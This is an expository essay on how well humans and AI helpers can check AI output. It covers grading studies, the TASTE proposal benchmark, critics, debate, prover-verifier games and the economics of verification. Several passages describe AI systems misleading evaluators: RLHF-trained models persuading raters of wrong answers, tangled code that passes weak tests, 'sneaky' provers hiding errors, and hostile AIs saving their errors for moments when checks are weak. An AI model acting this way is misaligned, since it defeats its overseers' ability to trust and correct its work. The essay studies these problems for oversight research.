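The graders seem to have noticed failures that are quick to see. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, which a grader can check against the request one item at a time. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to inspect its pages as images and correct the layout, among other checks, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Clients want readable documents, but a grader who decides largely on layout and instructions may not have checked the reasoning.

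The graders took an average of 109 minutes to review a task, according to the software they used. The professionals reported that doing the work took 404 minutes, about 3.7 times as long. The ratio for an ordinary user could be higher or lower, because the graders spent extra time reading at least two versions, but the human version also showed them what a good answer looked like.

Much of that advantage disappears if the reviewer often has to redo the work. GPT-5's version beat the expert's 39% of the time. Someone who reviews its work once and redoes everything that falls short spends about 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes per task. Waiting for the model adds four or five minutes, so the total saving is about 11%. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the same procedure takes about 15% longer than working without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues note that these estimates leave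 out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes that reach the client.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the GDPval tasks, adds that preferring one document to another doesn't show that either is good, since the human experts' versions may contain errors too. It also includes records of experts who did the tasks with AI, and notes that some tasks can take longer that way.

A fixed standard avoids the first problem. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported tests of six models, including newer versions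 of both, and none met the standard for employees. Epoch's reviewers could find the shortcomings because they knew the work well and had a written list of requirements. A user who asks an AI for help with something unfamiliar lacks both the knowledge and the list.

### More papers than reviewers can read

Writing a plausible scientific paper used to take so much time and expertise that many people with nothing worth publishing never tried. Ma argues that this effort acted as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened it without making papers much easier to check. Reviewers also use AI. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

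STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, the public list on its website contains 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have to read about 17 papers even if every paper had only one reader. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also grew, tripling in a year to 60,000, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*.

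The committee's explanation is that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The STOC call for papers therefore sets new rules:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and their names and papers are public.
- Authors must disclose any substantive use of AI. Reviewers may use it too, with the authors' consent.
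- One of the authors must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

The video requirement is the most unusual rule. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

This check takes little time. At 25 minutes each, all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours to watch, or 7 hours for each committee member, while a referee can spend days on a single difficult proof. But the check tests whether the author understands the paper, not whether the theorem is true. Alfred Kempe could no doubt have given a clear talk on his mistaken proof of the four-colour theorem. The rule will also exclude some correct results that an AI found and no author can explain. The committee accepts this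 because it wants speakers who can answer questions, and it calls the new rules experiments.

### Judging research proposals

A research proposal is even harder to judge than a paper, because there are no results yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research, the kind of work at the centre of the 2022 dispute over whether checking is easier than doing.

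Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, taking about six minutes per proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, a researcher from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% for preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. The researchers' confidence was therefore somewhat informative, unlike that of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions.

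Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the clearest cases, keeping only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these pairs. The estimate combines scores from different people because often no other researcher had read both proposals. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible.

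The 77% figure comes from pairs chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better, so it overstates how often experts would agree on an ordinary pair. It also measures agreement with another researcher's opinion, and nobody carried out the projects to find out which were worth doing.

AI models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answer 60% of the time. Most of the others scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

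A model can score below 50% if it consistently judges proposals by the wrong criterion. Baig and colleagues told both the models and the human researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did. On 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. A user who asks an AI which of two proposals is better should at least ask again with the order reversed.

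### Overlooked errors and real disagreements

The recorded discussions in TASTE show why experts judged the same proposal differently:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
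| They weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or from missing earlier work. Slower reading, a literature search or a colleague pointing out the mistake could have prevented many of these. The researchers could have caught these errors but overlooked them, perhaps because they had only six minutes per proposal. Lawyers who file invented citations also overlook errors they could have caught, and they have less excuse because they only need to look up a name.

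Another 44% of the disagreements came from different expectations or priorities, which rereading the proposal wouldn't settle. For example, someone would have to try a training method on larger models to settle whether it works on them. Even a project's outcome may not settle a disagreement about whether a modest but likely result is worth more than an ambitious long shot.

People can therefore be expected to catch invented sources, wrong sums and ignored instructions if someone checks for them. They are much less reliable at noticing a missing fact or predicting whether an idea will work. A manager can reduce the first kind of error by requiring a named person to open every source and repeat every calculation. In the flood briefing, these checks would expose an invented study but not the missing levee survey. To find that, the officer would have to search elsewhere or ask someone who knows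 the levee.

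## Making outputs easier for people to check

How much of an output a person can check depends partly on how the AI wrote it and on what help the person has. The officer with the flood briefing is unlikely to notice on their own that the levee survey is missing, but a second AI might point it out. However, training can also teach an AI to write outputs that are harder to check.

### Training on approval

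Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Training therefore rewards errors that the raters miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who check a model's outputs. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

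| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so the poor results weren't due to laziness.

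The training rewarded programs that passed a problem's two easiest tests. This was meant to approximate a hurried reviewer's checks, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still wrong. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before this training passed 58.3%, and its error was easier to find because the program was clearly laid out and failed the evaluator's first test.

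Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. The training software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained the answer, and the reward model was never given the passages. When they reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. When they used full passages and a newer model, and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They would be somewhat surprised if similar cuts explained most of the effect on programs.

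In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the design by arguing that real raters don't have time to check long sources either. The experiment is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it shows what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth. With no way to learn to answer correctly, the model learned to persuade people who had the whole passage in front of them.

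### AI critics

One remedy is to train an AI to point out flaws, since a flaw is often easier to confirm than to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight AI critiques. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. A reader can confirm this from the story's last line, which thanks "Minecraft Steve".

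People with AI critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Because they might simply have accepted whatever the AI wrote, Saunders and colleagues also used summaries written to hide a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them. The people who wrote these summaries considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

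OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues believe some people could still outperform CriticGPT.

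CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also reports more nonexistent ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, but their reviews also contained more invented or trivial problems. They deleted many of CriticGPT's comments, so their reviews had fewer of these problems than CriticGPT's own.

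McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. Part of this difference arises because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

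People can critique the critiques too. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small AI model answered 46.1% of a set of mathematics exam questions correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1%, and people who critiqued the AI's critiques reached 56.3%, only about three percentage points more.

### Debate in front of human judges

A critic may be wrong, so another remedy is debate, in which each AI can answer the other's claims before the judge decides.

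The early experiments on debate, reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people did not help judges answer questions about a passage. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate did help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Debate also beat *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Judges in such experiments can rely on verified quotations, which are small certificates. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and found that without a hidden text, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

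In two later experiments, AI systems debated before human judges without relying on a hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology, and chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words.

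| Experiment | Help for the judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The 16-point gain in the second experiment looks large partly because the debate group started so low. Its final accuracy was only about eight points better than guessing. Groups of judges whose votes were combined and weighted by confidence did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

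The single adviser in the second experiment was also a weak baseline for debate, because it argued for the false answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would score 50%. Real users more often have an AI that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Some participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This helped them when GPT-4's own answer was wrong but gave no advantage overall.

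In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and some of them had guidance from GPT-4 on what to look for. The guidance didn't help. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Debate is less reliable when the judge is an AI. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests a reason for such differences, based on code and logic problems. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge tested the critic's claims instead of trusting them. When debate failed, the judges checked much less for themselves after hearing a critic. A single critique gave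 most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

### Training a solver to be checkable

Critics and debaters help after the AI has written its output. Developers can also train the AI to write outputs that are easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this for school mathematics. The prover was a large language model, and the verifier was a model trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round of training had two stages:

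1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds.
2. The prover plays two roles. As the "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.

The next verifier is trained on the sneaky prover's tricks, so the prover has to find new ones. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that is easy to spot. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader will notice the mistake only by going back to the problem and seeing that Shawna's age should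 be 3 × 3.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training progressed, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifier was a language model, so it is encouraging that people also found the solutions it rated highly easier to judge.

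*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that when the prover was rewarded only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging those solutions as they did before the training. Training for checkability avoided this but improved correctness only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone.

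Models may not have to lose accuracy to make their solutions easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains one model to solve the problem and another to translate the solution into a form that a weaker model can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and the solver never has to write for a reader. The paper reports that separating the two tasks removed the loss of accuracy.

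### The helper's comments are also unchecked

A critique is itself an AI output, so it gives the user a second thing to check, but this is a small problem when the critique reports a specific flaw. In one of CriticGPT's examples, a program was supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir". It tested whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT's critique was that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A user can confirm this by creating "/safedir2" and using the program to open a file inside it.

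If the user runs such a test, an invented flaw mainly wastes their time, because the test won't confirm it. But a user who doesn't test it may reject good work or try to fix a program that had nothing wrong with it.

The objection is much stronger when the critic finds nothing. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people still missed 55% of the hidden flaws with the AI's help. If one summary in five has such a flaw and reviewers never raise false alarms, a review that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 15% without the AI's help, and to about 12% with it.

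### Helpers that are wrong or hostile

AI critiques still help when the author is hostile, as long as the critic is not. They helped people find flaws that human writers had hidden in summaries, though a capable AI might hide its flaws better.

A hostile adviser working alone makes judges less accurate. In the COVID-19 experiment, the accuracy of judges who began with mainstream scientific views fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard a single adviser, who did not always argue for the truth. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with a more capable adviser and became less accurate as a result.

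Debate limits this harm because one of the two debaters always defends the truth. The experimenters guaranteed this by assigning the sides, which a user who distrusts both AIs can't do. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the debaters with human judges also had not been trained to win debates. Carro and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes. But they report that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less of this exploitation than ordinary training with AI feedback produces.

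None of these experiments gave people a critic that deliberately concealed flaws. But Saunders and colleagues found that their models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. A reviewer could not distinguish this failure from deliberate concealment.

### A widening gap in ability

More capable AI models write more convincingly, but they are also better critics. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster. They saw no strong reason to expect this trend to continue, and found no sign that larger models were getting closer to reporting every flaw they could detect.

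People contribute less as the gap between their abilities and the AI's grows. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered questions better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that people may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This approach helps only while people know things the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two.

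Changing the format of AI advice may help a weak judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest AI judges were 6.3 points more accurate than with debate, but stronger judges were about three points less accurate. A judge who can follow only an answer the advisers agree on also has little protection if both advisers are hostile.

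Training for checkability became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier didn't get any harder to fool and the solutions became hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't do its job and that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too much like itself, although poorly chosen settings might also explain the failures.

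The method also needs problems with known answers, because the training rewards the sneaky prover for being wrong and the helpful one for being right. For problems that no person can solve, developers would have to train the AI on easier problems and hope that its solutions stay checkable on harder ones. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one set of school problems, so they could not test this.

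## Deciding when checking is worth its cost

People leave a lot of AI output unchecked even though they could check it, because checking takes time and most of the output is fine. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how long it takes, how often the AI is wrong, how many of the errors the check catches, and how much harm an error would do.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose a task takes *G* hours to do yourself, and checking an AI's version takes *C* hours. The AI is right with probability *p*, and the check catches a fraction *d* of its errors. An undetected error does as much harm as losing *L* hours. To keep the sums simple, assume that the AI's work takes almost no time, the check never rejects good work, and you make no mistakes yourself.

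| Option | Expected cost in hours |
|---|---|
| Do the work yourself | *G* |
| Use the AI's version unchecked | (1 − *p*)*L* |
| Check it and redo it if the check finds an error | *C* + (1 − *p*)*dG* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* |

If *G* = 10, *C* = 2, *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9, the expected loss is 2 + 1.8 + 0.02*L*, or 3.8 + 0.02*L* hours, with checking and 0.2*L* hours without it. Using the output unchecked loses the least time if an error wastes less than about 21 hours. Checking is best between 21 and 310 hours, and doing the work yourself is best above 310 hours.

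In general, checking is better than unchecked use when *L* is greater than *G* + *C*/((1 − *p*)*d*). Checking can be the best option only if *C* is less than *pdG*, which is 7.2 hours here. If a check takes longer, the user does better to use the output unchecked or not at all, whatever *L* is.

Often the user couldn't do the work at all. *G* then stands for what they lose by going without the output, and the formulas stay the same.

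### What moves the borders

Each row below changes one number in the example:

| Change | Checking pays above | Own work is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 hours | 310 hours |
| Checking takes 6 hours | 43 | 110 |
| The AI is right 95% of the time | 54 | 1,510 |
| The AI is right 99% of the time | 232 | 7,910 |
| The check catches 99% of errors | 20 | 3,010 |
| The check catches 50% of errors | 30 | 70 |

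The detection rate *d* hardly affects when to start checking, but it strongly affects when to stop relying on the check. Suppose an error would lose the user 300 hours and they believe the check catches 90% of errors. They expect to spend or lose 9.8 hours if they check, slightly less than if they did the work themselves. If the check really catches 50%, about the rate at which programmers spotted wrong AI-written assertions, the expected total is 2 + 1 + 30 = 33 hours. At *L* = 50, overestimating *d* in the same way does little harm, because the total for checking is still 8 hours, compared with 10 for each of the other two options.

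With a hostile AI, *p* and *d* are no longer fixed rates. The AI can answer correctly when little is at stake and save its errors for cases where the check is weak and *L* is large. If the check catches only one in ten of those errors, *pdG* is 0.8 hours, so a two-hour check is never worth doing.

The advice to do high-stakes work yourself also assumes that you make no mistakes. After the check in the first example, 2% of outputs still contain an error, and you redo another 18%. If your own work is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time, using the AI and checking its output is more reliable than doing the work yourself, and is the better choice however large *L* is.

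*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates a break-even point for using GPT-4 from an experiment with consultants. The researchers chose the task because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some advice on using it, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if an error did less harm than losing about 47 minutes.

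Checking also limits how much time AI can save. OpenAI said that AI models could do the office tasks in its GDPval benchmark roughly 100 times faster than experts, but this counted only the models' time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that reviewing a model's work on a task took more than a quarter as long as doing the task. Lijo points out that even if failed drafts took no time to fix, someone who reviewed all of GPT-5's work could be at most 3.6 times faster than someone working without AI.

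### Choosing how long to check

So far the check has had a fixed length, but a user can usually stop early or keep looking. In Lijo's model, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses the user 600. If the draft has a defect, each further minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft has an undetected defect is above 5/590, or about 0.85%.

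If 20% of drafts have a defect, the user should check for about 16 minutes, and if 2% do, for about four. Either way, 0.85% of the drafts go out with a defect. In this model, a better AI reduces checking time but not the share of drafts that go out with a defect, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and the user stops checking.

A user who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold may spend 12 minutes less on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall after counting the time lost to extra errors. Overestimating the rate tenfold wastes only about seven minutes. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.85%, the user would need to check about 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. Even that would not be enough if the AI were hostile and could tell when someone was auditing it.

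Lijo tested how overtrust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up each of the nine figures in a short financial brief. Three in ten briefs contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave this error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Adding a warning that the 3% rate was unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the rate was unverified and then looked up none of the figures in the brief. The experiment involved one model and no people.

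### When someone else pays for the errors

The person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the full cost of an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a worker who chooses between the same three options while an employer bears a different loss. It finds that the worker switches abruptly between options, so two people who differ only slightly in how well they check may behave very differently. It also shows that a more capable AI can leave the employer worse off.

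In the first example, suppose the firm loses 200 hours to an error but the employee loses only the equivalent of 30. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the employee checks its outputs, 2% of them still go out wrong, and the firm loses an average of 7.8 hours per task. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the employee is better off not checking, so 5% of outputs go out wrong and the firm's average loss rises to 10 hours per task.

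The firm could pay a bonus for each error caught. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to oversee AI may cost more as the AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. In the example, the bonus that makes a two-hour check worthwhile must be about 11 hours' pay when the AI is right 80% of the time, and 222 hours' pay when it is right 99% of the time.

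### Cheap generation and expensive verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that such problems will grow across the whole economy, because generating work is getting cheaper much faster than verifying it. They give each task two costs:

- cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

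The feedback delay is how long it takes for the truth to come out, from milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches to years for an investment. A firm automates a task when the first cost is below a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result when the second is below its budget for verification. This gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
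| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but never from right to left, so the Runaway Risk Zone grows. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to shrink, because AI takes over the routine work through which beginners become experts. Firms still use the unverified work because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk. As evidence that verification costs matter, Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output that people could verify in seconds.

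The growing gap follows largely from the assumptions. Catalini and colleagues leave computing power out of their formula for verification, and they count any check that software can carry out as part of the automated work. Lean's check of the Riemann proof would therefore not count as making verification easier. They consider using AI to verify AI, but assume a large penalty because both systems may miss the same errors. A large penalty is reasonable for copies of one model, but nobody has measured it, and AI critics have helped people find errors they would otherwise have missed.

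Unverified work isn't always harmful. In the model, harm equals the amount of AI work times the share nobody verifies times how far the AI has departed from what people want. If an AI is reliable and its errors do little damage, leaving its work unchecked is the right decision.

### The cost of checking an article

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, measured the gap for misinformation. They had seven AI models write false or misleading news articles, then had an AI agent with web search fact-check them:

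| Model that wrote the article | Cost to generate | Cost to fact-check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 cents | 20.67 cents | 147 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| Average for all seven | 1.45 cents | 17.86 cents | 12.4 |

The fact-checking costs are estimates, and web searches make up about two thirds of the average. A human fact-checker would cost far more. The agent also couldn't settle claims that depend on unpublished data or an expert's opinion.

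Checking an article can be worth the money even when it costs 169 times as much as generating it, because the generation cost hardly affects the break-even point. If one article in ten is false and the agent catches every false one, a 21.6-cent check is worth its cost whenever publishing a false article would do more than $2.16 of harm. The ratio matters more when someone wants to overwhelm the checkers. For $100, Grok-4.1-Fast could generate about 78,000 articles, and checking them would cost about $16,900.

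Checking also gets less effective when good outputs are rare. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) studies AI systems that generate possible discoveries, keep those that pass a check, and train on them. Suppose the check passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are right, it accepts all 100 and nine wrong ones. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only five in 1,000 candidates are new and right, the same check accepts all five and about ten wrong ones.

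### Checking an output in parts

A user can check part of an output. In *LLM verification*, the economist Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which several AI models confirm separate properties, such as whether the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. The checklist for a tax return would contain the tax rules, and the one for a legal memo would include the accuracy of its citations. Cunningham also recommends asking an AI for both an answer and a way to verify it, as programmers ask for a program and its tests.

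Some parts are much easier to check than others. The figures below are invented for the flood briefing, with a 10% chance of an error in each part. They leave out the time needed to correct any errors.

| Part | Time to check | Errors caught | Worth checking if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the cited works exist | 1 hour | 99% | 10 hours |
| Calculations | 2 hours | 90% | 22 hours |
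| Reasoning | 6 hours | 60% | 100 hours |
| Missing facts | 10 hours | 20% | 500 hours |

If any error would lead to the loss of 150 hours, the officer should check the first three parts and skip the fourth. But errors in different parts rarely do equal harm. A missing survey of a cracked levee could lead to the loss of far more than 500 hours, so the least efficient check may be the most important.

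Cunningham is more optimistic than Catalini and colleagues because he expects AI to make checking easier too, and thinks it may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them. He also argues that easier generation and easier checking make each other more valuable. Suppose one idea in ten is worth 100 hours and the rest are worthless. Having ten ideas to test instead of one adds about 44 hours of expected value if each test takes two hours, but less than six if each takes nine.

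One person can also make checking faster for every later reader. Ma proposes that authors publish each scientific paper with a "blueprint", a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. A blueprint that takes the author 40 hours to make is worthwhile if it saves 50 readers an hour each.

### Unchecked and uncheckable

Much AI output that people could check therefore goes unchecked because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. For example, a programmer could have read most of the AI agents' pull requests that had no recorded review. Such cases show that users often take the useful part of an output on trust, as the argument concludes, but they are not evidence for premise 3, that users cannot confirm what they could not have produced.

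People may check more AI output if they are penalized for its errors. A lawyer who faces a fine for invented citations has a reason to look them up, and a cheaper search tool makes that easier. Neither the fine nor the tool helps if no check available before the decision would catch the error. In that case, *d* in the break-even formula is close to zero however much the user spends on checking, and the user can only use the output on trust or go without it.

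Catalini and colleagues put both kinds of task in the Runaway Risk Zone, although they single out tasks that no budget could verify. In their account, a long feedback delay raises the cost of verification just as a high wage does. But a larger budget can pay for more hours of an expert's time, whereas the river basin's engineers cannot find out now what the rainfall will be in twenty years, however much they spend.

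Some checks, such as running a program on every possible input, are possible in theory but would take far more time or computing power than anyone has. A user who must decide whether to rely on the program before someone finds a practical check is no better off than if the program were uncheckable.
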